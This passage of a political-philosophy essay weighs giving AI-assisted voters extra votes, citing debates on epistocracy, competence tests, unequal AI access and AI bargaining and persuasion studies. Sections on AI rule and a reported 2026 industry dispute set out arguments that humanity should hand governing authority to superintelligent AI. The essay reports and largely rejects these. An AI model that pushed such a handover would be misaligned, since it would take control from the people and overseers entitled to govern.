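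Estlund thinks some people can legitimately hold power over others, but that political power needs a justification every reasonable citizen could accept. Selfish or crazy objections don't count, such as the complaint that an arrangement fails to make the objector king or gives too much power to the fairies. A mistaken objection may still count if a reasonable person could hold it. In the Cato Unbound (2006) debate, Estlund applies this test to Caplan's economists. Even if they know best, some reasonable citizens may doubt it, so it would be wrong to expect those citizens to accept economists' extra votes as legitimate.

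This requirement lets Estlund accept that a well-educated population would probably govern itself better than an uneducated one. He denies that everyone must therefore accept extra votes for the educated part of a population, because those people might share other traits that make their votes worse. The same distinction applies to AI advice. It would be hard to deny that a town where everyone had an excellent adviser would judge a claim about cooling water better. But a resident could reasonably doubt that the neighbours who now use AI would choose better for the town. She would have a specific reason for doubt on Question 1, since the companies that supply the chatbots also need data centres. Her suspicion may be unfounded, but it is certainly more reasonable than a belief in fairies.

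In *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, Mulligan replies that Estlund's test is far too easy to fail. He argues that an objection to epistocracy is worthless if it would also rule out democracy and every other plausible system. If reasonable suspicion is enough to defeat Mill's scheme, it also defeats equal votes, because citizens could reasonably suspect that a democratic electorate has damaging traits of its own. Mulligan supports this suspicion with research on voters' knowledge, rationality and motives.

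Mulligan's reply works against anyone who defends equal votes by arguing that ordinary voters judge well. Estlund doesn't make that argument in his 2003 essay. He says equal voting would need a defence on other grounds, such as fairness or respect, and declines to provide one. So the reply favours neither side, because if no claim about who judges best can pass the test, competence can't justify any distribution of votes, equal or unequal, and the choice must be justified some other way.

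### Equality

Most of Estlund's allies appeal to equality. Thomas Christiano bases his argument on what citizens can see for themselves. In a passage that Landa and Pevnick quote, he says that there is "no public way of demonstrating the superiority of competence" that would satisfy people from an egalitarian standpoint. Distributing power by competence would therefore give many people reason to believe that their society was neglecting their interests. Although passengers can agree on what makes a good pilot, citizens disagree about what makes a good voter, often for the same reasons that they disagree about policy.

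Niko Kolodny's objection to unequal votes would remain even if everyone agreed on who was competent. He is concerned with social relations in which some people stand above others, and he regards an equal opportunity to influence political decisions as part of living together as equals. Jeremy Waldron begins from the fact that people disagree in good faith about justice. He argues that counting each person's view once respects all of them as capable of thinking about the question. If one resident gets two votes and her neighbour gets one, the neighbour's view counts for half as much before anyone has heard it.

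Mill's answer, published in 1861, is that having less say is quite different from having none. Everyone has a right to feel insulted at counting for nothing, he wrote, but only a fool is offended when others acknowledge that someone else knows more. This seems optimistic about how people feel. It is also a weak answer to Kolodny, whose objection does not depend on whether anyone feels insulted.

A better reply is that democracies already give some people far more power than others. Estlund lists elected legislators, appointed officials and judges, and adds that a voter in Rhode Island has more influence over the make-up of Congress than a voter in New York. He is not sure he wants to reject any of these inequalities. Landa and Pevnick go further and describe representative government as an acceptable kind of epistocracy. Elections can select capable people, and holding office gives them the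 time and incentive to become more capable. None of this requires the public to agree beforehand on a test of competence.

A council member differs from a resident with a second vote, however, because other residents, each with one vote, gave her the extra power and can take it away at the next election. Limiting how long someone holds power would not be enough by itself. Landa and Pevnick imagine an intelligence test every four years, after which only the top tenth of scorers may vote, and they think the usual objections would still apply even though the ruling group would change. If a town adopted plural voting by an equal vote, the residents who lost influence would have less power to repeal it than they had to approve it, which is a good reason to treat that vote differently from an ordinary election.

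These arguments don't show that equality is worth keeping however much error it causes. If equal votes led a town into disasters that giving better judges a few extra votes would prevent, the residents with one vote would suffer too, so concern for their interests would count in favour of the change. Christiano's and Kolodny's objections are strongest where the gain in accuracy is small, as it usually is in a large electorate whose members judge reasonably independently.

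### When the competence comes from a tool

Mill assumed that competence takes years to acquire. A labourer in 1861 could not become a graduate before the next election, so the choice was between giving the educated more weight and accepting the judgment of the uneducated. But a city can give AI advice to more people within weeks. Even setting fairness aside, in the earlier example of 1,001 voters, giving good advice to 200 voters and keeping votes equal led to better decisions than giving it to 101 voters and doubling their votes.

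Turner notes that Mill conceded in his *Autobiography* (1873) that plural voting might be unnecessary where everyone had an adequate education. Mulligan cites research suggesting that a group improves its decisions most efficiently by investing in its least competent members, which he presents as a reason to spend more on the poor. If that investment is a good AI adviser and some help using it, the reason for giving other people extra votes may disappear before a city finishes designing the rules. There would still be a danger of everyone relying on the same adviser, which extra votes would make worse.

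A voter's competence may also come from the AI she uses. If she only passes on its answers, an extra vote for her is in effect an extra vote for the AI. If accuracy is all that matters, its source is irrelevant, and we do not usually discount an engineer's opinion because she read a gauge to form it. But an engineer knows when the gauge is likely to be broken, while people who use an AI may not know when it is wrong. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who saw an AI's suggestions were less accurate than unaided people on the questions that the AI got wrong.

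Mill's reasons for giving some people extra votes apply poorly to someone who relies on AI. He wrote that only "individual mental superiority" could justify counting one person's opinion as more than one. Giving extra votes to people with a chatbot would encourage citizens to buy a subscription rather than to respect wisdom, which comes close to the property qualification that Mill called "supremely odious".

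The competence people gain from using AI is also unstable. A graduate keeps most of her education for life, but an AI user can lose her advantage when her subscription lapses, and the California voters in the BallotBot trial had lost theirs after a week. A company can change its model between elections, which changes the judgment of everyone who relies on it. Any extra weight would therefore have to go to a particular judgment, based on how it was formed, rather than to a person. That may work for ratings on a company's platform, but it is hard to imagine at a polling station.

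### Rule by the AI itself

If AI-assisted voters get extra votes because of the model's judgment rather than their own, a consistent epistocrat might let the model decide without them. *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (Donahue, 2025) considers rule by an AI that is more likely to decide correctly than any humans, individually or collectively. Such an AI would be a pure case of Aristotle's exception, a ruler whose decisions nobody else could improve.

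Donahue argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by AI. Some of them do lose their force. An AI ruler would not place one group of citizens above another, so no resident would have to accept a neighbour as her political superior. Nor would it belong to an educated class with its own interests, though it might well have faults introduced by its makers.

Donahue's remaining objection is that no form of epistocracy gives a people, acting together, enough opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. A town that debates for a year and decides to make sacrifices to protect a desert has done something its residents can be proud of. If an AI had ordered the same protection, the desert would be just as safe, but the town would have achieved nothing by obeying. Individuals could still be kind or brave in their own lives, but they could not join together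 to end an injustice through politics, as earlier generations did.

The obvious reply is that others suffer for these achievements. A people can earn credit for deciding well only if it is able to decide badly, and those harmed by its bad decisions may not think the credit worth the harm. Children and foreigners, who have no vote, bear some of the harm without sharing in the achievement. The objection is therefore much more persuasive when a mistake would be bearable than when it could kill thousands of people.

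This objection also counts less against AI advice than against AI rule. A student who learns from a good tutor can still take credit for her work, and a town that debates an AI's analysis before deciding has still made its own decision. Giving extra votes to people who merely relay the AI's answer is more like rule than advice. It would bring some of the accuracy of AI rule and some of its drawbacks, while looking like an ordinary election.

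### The dispute of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, leaders of AI companies quarreled publicly over a version of this question. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard in October that the industry had quietly accepted that machines would replace people as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share "the intuition that it is inevitable", rather than a belief that it is good. "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy," he said. He published the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), noting that the views were his own.

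The writer Ruxandra Teslo reported similar attitudes that month. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an unnamed developer at a large AI company says that rule by a superintelligent AI is not his preferred outcome, but that he "cannot see any other option".

On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of Anthropic, which makes Claude, believed that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. In Mills's account, they reasoned that once an AI had shown it could avert disasters more reliably than people could, people would have no good excuse for keeping control, and that keeping it might even be wrong. This argument applies to AI the premise that whoever chooses better should have more power. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,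 who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decided worse.

Rival executives had already objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control, and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

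Amodei answered the same day. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and described handing governance to AI as "a terrible idea". He wrote that society should not sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, adds that Amodei compared the question with old arguments about autocracy, which efficiency would not justify either. He distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he thought more autonomy for AI would often save lives.

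He also accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), quotes him as saying that they repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, sided with him against the slogans. Axios, which published both of Mills's articles, stood by its reporting.

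Not everyone accepted Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argued on 5 December that one could reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

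Altman and Amodei disagreed less about the principle than their quarrel suggests. Altman had used the same phrase as Amodei, "terrible idea", for a gradual handover of society's future. Both were in effect rejecting the idea that better judgment justifies political power, and Amodei's appeal to legitimacy is close to Estlund's. Amodei also has some grounds for distinguishing tasks from governing. Nearly everyone agrees on what a car journey should achieve, and crash statistics show whether an AI drives better than people do. A town deciding what to do with its desert has neither an agreed goal nor comparable statistics.

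But the distinction is less clear when an AI governs through its users. If the people who followed one AI's advice had enough extra votes to decide every question, humans would still cast every ballot, and nobody would have voted to give the AI power.

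## Finding out who the better judges are

A rule that gives better judges extra votes needs a way to find them. Officials can't observe how likely a resident is to be right about a data centre, so they would have to rely on a proxy such as a degree, a test score or a record of AI use. Even if the proxy identifies people with real knowledge, they may vote worse than everyone else.

### The demographic objection

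The demographic objection is that knowledgeable voters may share other traits that make their votes worse. Estlund raised it against Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. In his simplest example, the people who seek an education are more racist than others and remain so after they graduate. Education improves their judgment, but their racism may cancel this out.

If graduates were disproportionately white, male and rich, officials could try to correct for this by giving the extra votes to a subset of graduates with the same mix of races, sexes and classes as the whole population. Estlund answers that someone might still suspect this subset of containing too many racists, which officials could hardly check. Someone else might suspect that some harmful trait is more common among educated people, without knowing which trait it is. Estlund imagines, for example, that highly educated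 people turn out to be more sexually frustrated and therefore govern with an irrational puritanism. He doesn't claim that any such trait exists, but under his test of legitimacy it is enough that a reasonable citizen could suspect one.

In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, Ingham and Wiens state this suspicion as a statistical objection. They argue that epistocrats start from the plausible premise that knowledge makes a person more likely to vote correctly, and infer that knowledgeable people are more likely to vote correctly than others. But the premise describes the effect of knowledge on one person, while the conclusion compares two groups who may differ in many other ways.

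They compare this to statins, drugs that reduce the risk of cardiovascular disease. Even if statins lower every patient's risk, people who take them can have a higher risk than people who don't, because people usually start taking them when their risk is already high.

Ingham and Wiens draw the political case as a diagram with two paths to a person's vote:

F → C → V

F → A → V

F is a background factor, C is competence, meaning measurable knowledge or ability, A is some other attribute, and V is the vote. For example, a person might have affluent friends who admire political knowledge (F). Such friends make her more likely to learn the candidates' positions (C), which improves her vote. They also influence her cultural attitudes (A), which affect her vote separately and may make it worse. A rule that selects people for C also selects them for A, so whether it improves the vote depends on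 which of the two has the larger effect.

The other attribute need not be a prejudice or any other fault. Suppose that Party A is the better choice in an election, and that most graduates belong to the dominant racial group. Minority voters may favour Party A because its rival once encouraged racial division, or because they work in unionised jobs and Party A has ties to the unions. They would vote correctly more often than the graduates, but for reasons unrelated to what makes Party A better. In another election, the same loyalties could lead them to the wrong choice.

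Differences in motivation could have a similar effect even if everyone had the same opportunities to learn. One vote almost never decides an election, so people have little practical reason to study politics. Those who study it anyway may enjoy confirming what they already believe, or want material for arguments. A knowledge test would then favour committed partisans over people who might change their minds in light of new information.

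*Is Epistocracy Irrational?* (Gibbons 2022) reviews research in which people who knew more about politics were also more partisan. In experiments by Milton Lodge and Charles Taber, they were more likely to seek out arguments for their own side and spent more effort attacking arguments against it. Gibbons, who is sympathetic to epistocracy, replies that the experimenters used a general political quiz to identify knowledgeable people, and that an epistocracy might use a different standard. He also points out that a study of how individuals reason can't show which political system makes better decisions.

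### A worked example with AI users

The same thing could happen with AI. In an example with invented numbers, AI help adds 10 percentage points to anyone's accuracy on questions about a proposed data centre. The people who use AI would be right 50 percent of the time without it, because many have a stake in the industry and believe its claims too readily. Those who don't use it are right 65 percent of the time.

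| Group | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who use AI | 50% | 60% |
| People who don't | 65% | 75% |

Even with AI help, users are therefore right 60 percent of the time, which is less often than non-users. If everyone's errors are independent, the log-odds formula gives a user about two thirds of a non-user's weight. A panel of two users and three non-users, each with one vote, is right 73.3 percent of the time. Giving the users two votes each lowers this to 70.5 percent. Keeping the votes equal and giving the other three AI help raises it to 82.7 percent.

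The trials with chatbots can't rule this out. In the BallotBot trial, for example, the researchers decided who received the chatbot. This is a good way to measure the 10 points that AI adds, but it doesn't show how people who choose to use AI compare with people who don't. A survey could compare those two groups, but it couldn't separate the effect of AI from other differences between them. It would find that AI users were less accurate, and a careless reader might conclude that AI had misled them.

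A stake in the industry would make people lean towards the developer's side, which would make them more accurate when the developer is right and less accurate when it is wrong. Suppose the developer favours Yes, and AI users vote Yes 80 percent of the time when Yes is correct and 60 percent of the time when No is correct. If each answer is correct equally often, they are right 60 percent of the time. A Yes vote multiplies the odds on Yes by 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, while a No vote multiplies the odds on No by 0.4/0.2, or 2. If votes are weighted by the logarithms of these factors, a No vote should count more than twice as much as a Yes vote. To weight people's votes accurately, officials would need to know their loyalties as well as whether they had used AI.

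Ingham and Wiens conclude that we have no reason to expect the voters in an epistocracy to do better than the average democratic voter. This seems too strong. Suppose that non-users of AI are right 65 percent of the time, and that AI users' accuracy without AI is equally likely to be 50 or 80 percent. If AI raises those figures to 60 and 90, users would be right 75 percent of the time on average. Uncertainty about people's other traits doesn't cancel a known benefit unless there is some reason to expect those traits to be harmful. Ingham and Wiens could reply that "equally likely" is a guess, but an official setting weights has to make some guess. In a vote on a data centre, there is a specific reason to suspect AI users of bias, since people who work in or invest in the industry probably use AI more than most.

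The objection is weaker for technical decisions. Ingham and Wiens accept that engineers should choose between two bridge designs, because an engineer's race or class probably doesn't affect which design she judges better, and a panel can exclude anyone with a conflict of interest. Checking a developer's figures for cooling water is fairly similar to choosing a bridge design, but deciding whether a town should have data centres at all is much less so.

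### Brennan's and Gibbons's replies

Brennan replies that democracies have the same problem. In *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020), he points out that rich, employed and ethnic-majority citizens vote at higher rates than others, even where voting is compulsory. Anyone who objects to an unrepresentative electorate should therefore also object to existing democracies.

Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, accepts that turnout is unequal. In the 2020 US election, 70.9 percent of eligible white voters cast a ballot, compared with 58.4 percent of eligible non-white voters. But he argues that an unused vote still protects its owner, because politicians know that a group they anger might turn out next time, which people without a vote can't do. The argument is weaker against plural voting because everyone keeps at least one vote, though politicians have less to fear from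 a group with fewer votes.

Brennan also argues that a privileged electorate wouldn't necessarily favour itself, because research shows that people vote for what they believe is good for their country. Kogelmann examined the studies behind this claim and found that many of them did not measure voting. One found that self-interest did not explain white Americans' opposition to busing, the policy of sending pupils to schools outside their neighbourhoods to reduce segregation. Racial intolerance and conservatism explained it better, so people can evidently be unselfish and still be biased. Self-interest does sometimes matter when the stakes are direct. In California's tax revolt, people with higher tax bills were more likely to support tax cuts, and public employees were more likely to oppose them.

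Finally, Brennan replies that some forms of epistocracy escape the objection. In *The Demographic Objection to Democracy*, he ranks eight systems by how little extra power they give to advantaged groups. Two kinds of epistocracy take the top two places, and two versions of universal suffrage come third and fourth. Plural voting, which gives some people extra votes, is seventh, above only restricted suffrage. So even if his ranking is correct, it doesn't support giving extra votes to people with AI advice.

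His top choice is enlightened preference voting. Everyone votes, takes a knowledge test and gives demographic details. A statistical model then estimates how the same population would have voted if fully informed. Ingham and Wiens object that the model can correct only for measured traits. A version for AI would compare users and non-users of the same age, income and education, and treat the remaining difference in their votes as the effect of AI advice. If the users also owned more technology shares and nobody had asked about that, the model would attribute the influence of the shares to better information and adjust the whole town's vote accordingly.

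The other is the enfranchisement lottery, which López-Guerra (2021) defends as a permissible alternative to universal suffrage. Officials draw a random sample of citizens, who take part in an exercise designed to make them more competent. Only these citizens vote. Ingham and Wiens agree that this avoids the objection if everyone in the sample takes part, since the voters then differ from the population only in their training. They add that the objection applies again to Brennan's version, because it requires people to pass a test at the end.

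In the invented example, if 40 percent of residents use AI, the average resident would be right 59 percent of the time without it. A random sample of residents given AI help would be right 69 percent of the time on average, compared with 63 percent for the actual mix of users and non-users. The sample does better because officials choose who gets the help, so it no longer goes mainly to people with a stake in the industry.

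In *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* (2025), Gibbons argues that the objection also counts against extending power to people who know less, because they too may have traits that make their decisions worse. If we lived in an epistocracy, we would have no reason to expect equal votes to improve decisions. The same doubt applies to proposals to give young people's votes more weight so that governments care more about the future. Young people will live with the consequences for longer, but they may also be less mature.

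Gibbons is right that the objection can't show that equal votes produce the best decisions. In practice it favours whatever system already exists, since anyone who wants a change has to show that the people gaining power will use it well. This counts against extra votes for AI users in an ordinary election, but it would count just as much against equal votes in an organisation that had always given its experts more. Evidence could settle the matter in particular cases. Gibbons cites research finding that independent central banks, a limited form of epistocracy within democracies, have delivered lower inflation than banks under political control, but there is no comparable record for weighted votes on data centres.

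### Whether informed voters know what others want

Informed voters may also lack knowledge that less informed people have. In *An Epistemic Problem for Epistocracy*, Méndez (2021) distinguishes a policy's content from its form, the way officials carry it out. She argues that an electorate of well-informed people might choose better content but would know little about the form that others prefer, because most of its members would come from similar, privileged backgrounds. She calls this the Information Gap Problem. In a vote on data centres, an AI-assisted resident might estimate the rent correctly but not know which neighbours sleep during the day and would mind the noise most.

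In *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem* (2022), Gibbons replies that the problem is overstated. He argues that Méndez gives little reason to think this information matters much for policy, and that carrying out a policy well also requires factual knowledge. Even if the gap has costs, the benefits of a better-informed electorate might outweigh them. He adds that the gap would be smaller under plural voting, where politicians still need everyone's votes, and that an easy test would admit a broader group of people.

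In *The Severity of the Information Gap Problem for Epistocracy*, Méndez (2023) answered with the example of Transantiago, a public transport system that Chile introduced in 2007. The planners knew too little about which routes mattered most to passengers, and had to make changes afterwards. She also denies that plural voting avoids the problem, because giving some people extra weight always reduces the influence of others. She notes that voting is usually the only binding way for most citizens to express a preference.

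The bus example shows that experts can miss what ordinary users know. But passengers could have told the planners about their routes in a survey, without a vote, so the example mainly supports asking people. Votes still matter because they give officials a reason to ask. If AI users had double votes, a council could more safely ignore a neighbourhood where few people used AI.

### Degrees and knowledge tests

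Mill favoured education as evidence of competence. A degree is easy to verify, and few people would spend years earning one just to gain an extra vote. But a degree in history is poor evidence that someone understands cooling systems, and any degree also reflects family income and other advantages. A degree also doesn't show whether someone consulted an AI about the question on the ballot, or would notice if the AI was wrong.

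Brennan suggests a test. According to Kogelmann, Brennan's proposals include the US citizenship exam, questions from a national election survey, and a score of at least three on the Advanced Placement exams in economics and political science, which American pupils take at the end of secondary school. Kogelmann thinks such tests can measure knowledge and reasoning, and perhaps the ability to reason about moral problems. But he argues that competent voters must also be motivated to do what is right, which no exam can measure because anyone who wanted a vote would answer yes to the question "Do you always try to act justly?"

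Using some other sign of good motives would not help for long either. Kogelmann's example is volunteering. Most volunteers may be morally motivated at first, so the authorities give the vote to people who volunteer enough hours. People who want political power then start volunteering to get the vote, and volunteering stops being a sign of good motives.

Méndez also points out that being informed is different from being able to choose well, and that to measure that ability, officials would have to watch people make decisions over a long period. She thinks this would cost too much, which is probably why most epistocrats settle for testing what people know.

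AI makes even that simpler test much less useful. Suppose a town sets ten questions and requires nine correct answers. An expert who answers 90 percent of questions correctly passes 74 percent of the time, and an ordinary resident who answers 60 percent correctly passes about 5 percent of the time. If one resident in ten is an expert, about 64 percent of those who pass are experts. Now suppose that a third of the ordinary residents paste the questions into an AI that is right 95 percent of the time. They pass 91 percent of the time, so most of the people who pass did so by using an AI, and only about 20 percent are experts.

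Participants in the BallotBot trial often did the same with their quiz. A supervised exam without AI would prevent this, but it would not measure how accurate residents are with AI's help, which is what matters when they fill in a postal ballot at home.

A better test would let people use the AI and include some questions that it gets wrong. This would measure whether they could catch its errors, since pasting in those questions would give them wrong answers. The organisers would need to find such questions and be sure of the answers themselves, and would probably need new questions whenever a company updated its model.

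### Records of AI use

A town could skip the test and give extra weight to anyone who could show that they had consulted an AI. But people who know that their AI use is being counted may use it just to raise the count. In May 2026, *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) described reports that Amazon employees were running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb an internal leaderboard, which ranked them by tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes. Amazon had told them that the count would not affect their performance reviews, but several employees worried that managers watched it anyway.

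An employee at Meta built a similar leaderboard covering roughly 85,000 workers, who together used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of more than 700 million each. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, has said that his best engineer spends the equivalent of his salary on tokens and is five to ten times more productive as a result. So heavy use can accompany good work, but the leaderboard couldn't distinguish that engineer from someone giving an AI pointless tasks. Roytburg cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. According to SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals, Amazon has reportedly shut down its leaderboard.

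Residents would have a similar incentive if a log of AI use earned them a second vote. Someone could leave a chatbot summarising pamphlets overnight and never read the summaries. Officials would have to read her conversations to tell whether she had thought about the summaries, and those conversations might reveal how she intended to vote.

### Track records

A record of past answers is harder to fake, and it measures accuracy directly. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters, people with proven forecasting records, did about as well as subject experts, and that both groups did much better than educated members of the public.

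This is good evidence that scoring can identify groups of better judges. But according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's summary of the results, the forecasters underestimated AI progress. This was especially true of the superforecasters, despite their strong records on other subjects. Language models scored much higher than expected on several standard tests, including one of mathematics.

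Scoring individuals takes a lot of questions unless the differences between them are large. About 15 independent questions are enough to separate a judge who is right 90 percent of the time from one who is right 60 percent by two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Separating 65 percent from 60 takes about 750. Few residents would answer that many, and the AI they used would change several times before they finished. A record built with one model is weak evidence of how well the same person will do with the next.

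The questions also need answers that people can check. A forecaster can find out whether a language model reached a certain score by a certain date, but not what a Yes vote in Boulder City would have done to electricity bills. Some questions about values never resolve, such as how much desert a town should give up for lower taxes. A town could weight people's votes on this question by their record on factual ones, but that would assume people who forecast well also have better priorities.

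### Who would set the test

Many of these difficulties would remain even if everyone were honest, but measures of competence have also been used to exclude people. Literacy tests in the American South took the vote from poor Black citizens by disqualifying people who failed them. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 banned such tests. Most critics object that the tests were unfair, but Estlund argues that they also led to worse decisions. Even if the remaining voters had tried to be fair to everyone, they would have known less about the lives and interests of the people excluded.

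He would object even to a literacy rule corrected for race, class and gender, for the same reason he rejects the corrected group of graduates. Méndez complains that epistocrats rely on empirical evidence of voters' ignorance but seem less willing to consider what happened when countries restricted the electorate.

A test can also favour one side without containing any false statements. In Boulder City, readers of the supporters' arguments would know how much water it takes to fill a data centre's cooling system, while readers of the opponents' arguments would know whether most of the water a data centre uses goes into cooling or into generating its electricity. An examiner could ask either question, and both have correct answers, but her choice would help decide who received extra votes. Ingham and Wiens make the general point that examiners' biases can influence study materials and exams.

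Méndez first suggested that neutral outsiders could solve this problem, but later accepted that it might be more serious than she had thought. Gibbons thinks it is extremely difficult to protect an epistocracy from people who would manipulate it for their own benefit. Brennan has proposed giving all citizens an equal vote on what a competence test should cover. This would make the test more legitimate, but it would rely on the judgment of the same electorate the test is supposed to improve. *The promise and peril of epistocracy* (2019) suggests that the biggest problem with epistocracy may be that we don't know enough to make it work.

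If the measure involved AI, the companies that make AI systems would be hard to keep out. They hold the logs of who used which model, and they know more than anyone about how often each model is wrong. They also need data centres, and would gain customers if a subscription came with a second vote. A company could benefit without falsifying anything, by choosing test questions on which its own model does well or recommending a standard that only its most expensive model meets. A town could appoint an independent examiner instead, but the examiner would still need the company's records to verify what a resident had asked and which model had answered.

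## Unequal access to AI among citizens with equal votes

If a town gives up on measuring competence and keeps one vote per person, its residents still have very unequal access to AI. The Boulder City resident with a strong model can have it read the whole planning file, draft a submission to the council and write a different letter to every household on her street. Each neighbour she persuades to switch sides moves the margin by two votes, as much as two extra votes of her own would. Equal votes don't limit this influence, and companies and campaigns can use AI the same way with far more money.

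### Availability, quality and quantity

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025, revised August 2026) offers a framework for these differences. It covers AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. One person can have an advantage over another in the availability, quality or quantity of their agents.

An AI agent may be unavailable to someone because no company offers it in her country or because she lacks the connection to run it. Even where it is available, it may be of little use to her because she can't afford it, it handles her language badly, or she doesn't know how to give it a complicated task.

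Quality includes an agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, disposition and ability to use outside tools such as databases. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality, since an agent without tools can advise but cannot act. A free chatbot might explain a developer's water figures to a resident, while an agent with more tools could also find the developer's permits in other towns and request missing documents.

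Agents differ most from earlier technology in how many of them one person can run, since running hundreds is more like directing a workforce than using a good tool. If residents with one agent each write careful objections to a project, a developer with a thousand agents could answer them all the same night. Sharp and colleagues warn that well-funded groups could overwhelm public consultations in this way. More agents don't always help, though, because very similar agents tend to duplicate each other's work.

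AI could also narrow gaps between citizens. Agents can fill in forms, draft policy proposals and run campaigns, which used to require paid experts or a lot of free time. Some studies of firms found that AI helped the least experienced workers most, though Sharp and colleagues doubt that this levelling will last once agents do whole jobs rather than assist the people doing them. If a cheap agent is good enough for most purposes, a richer neighbour gains little by paying for a better one. But people with few alternatives may come to depend on their agents more than others do, and would then suffer more when the service fails or gets worse.

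*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) adds that agents could reduce the power that online platforms have over their users, so a world with unequal agents might still be more equal than today's. Nobody has measured most of this. Sharp and colleagues ask researchers to start with basic facts, such as how many people use agents at each income level.

### Who uses AI

Some of those facts are available for AI in general. In June 2025 the US Census Bureau asked adults whether anyone in their household had used AI in the past two months, and 57 percent said yes. The table shows the figures that USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports for several groups. The last column shows how many votes the average member of each group would have if everyone in an AI-using household received a second vote.

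| Group | Household used AI | Average votes |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $25,000 | 40.2% | 1.40 |
| Income of $150,000 or more | 76.7% | 1.77 |
| Did not complete high school | 29.6% | 1.30 |
| High-school diploma | 46.1% | 1.46 |
| Some college | 55.8% | 1.56 |

The share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent in August, according to polling by Ipsos and the research group Epoch AI, reported in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman, 2026). The Pew Research Center had already put daily use at about one in four in February, so the two polls probably asked different questions, and the growth is more informative than the levels. Neither poll shows whether the gap in use between rich and poor is closing.

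Far fewer people pay for AI than use it. *A handful of American households pay for AI* (Bisaha, 2026) reports that 3 percent of US households buy AI for personal use. *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026) cites PNC Bank card data that put the share at about 2 percent, more than double the share a year earlier. Most of these households pay $20 a month, and the average subscription lasts seven months. Card data don't include people who use a paid model through an employer, so these figures undercount the people with access to better models. But people with such jobs may already have other advantages.

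Figures that compare countries are harder to find. Sharp and colleagues cite research showing that ChatGPT spread quickly in low- and middle-income countries, and much further than earlier, more technical AI tools. They credit its plain-language interface. They also warn that governments may one day permit exports of only weaker versions of the best agents, as some already restrict exports of advanced chips.

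### When a stronger agent does the bargaining

Markets make it easy to test whether a better model gets its user a better result, because prices show who did well. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. The agents interviewed the employees, then haggled without consulting them again. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

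For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were about 12 to 13 percent of the average price, which was about $20. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle for $38. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users.

People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated the Opus agents' deals 4.05 on average and the Haiku agents' deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference either, so users could not make up for a weak model with firmer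 instructions.

This was a pilot with volunteers from the company that sells both models. Results from simulated markets are less consistent. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger models from the same family got better deals as both buyers and sellers. But *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that bargaining scores did not consistently rise with model size.

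The result still matters for public decisions because many of them end in a negotiation. If Boulder City had voted Yes and a data-centre company had then negotiated its lease with a better agent than the city's, the city could have received less rent even though every vote had counted equally, and residents might never have found out.

### What AI can do in a persuasive conversation

Persuading voters affects a result more directly, and two large studies published in late 2025 measured how well AI does it. The first, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), randomly assigned people to chatbots that argued for one candidate or the other. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot that discussed Kamala Harris's policies moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that argued for Donald Trump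 moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him (Waldron, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, 2026). In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

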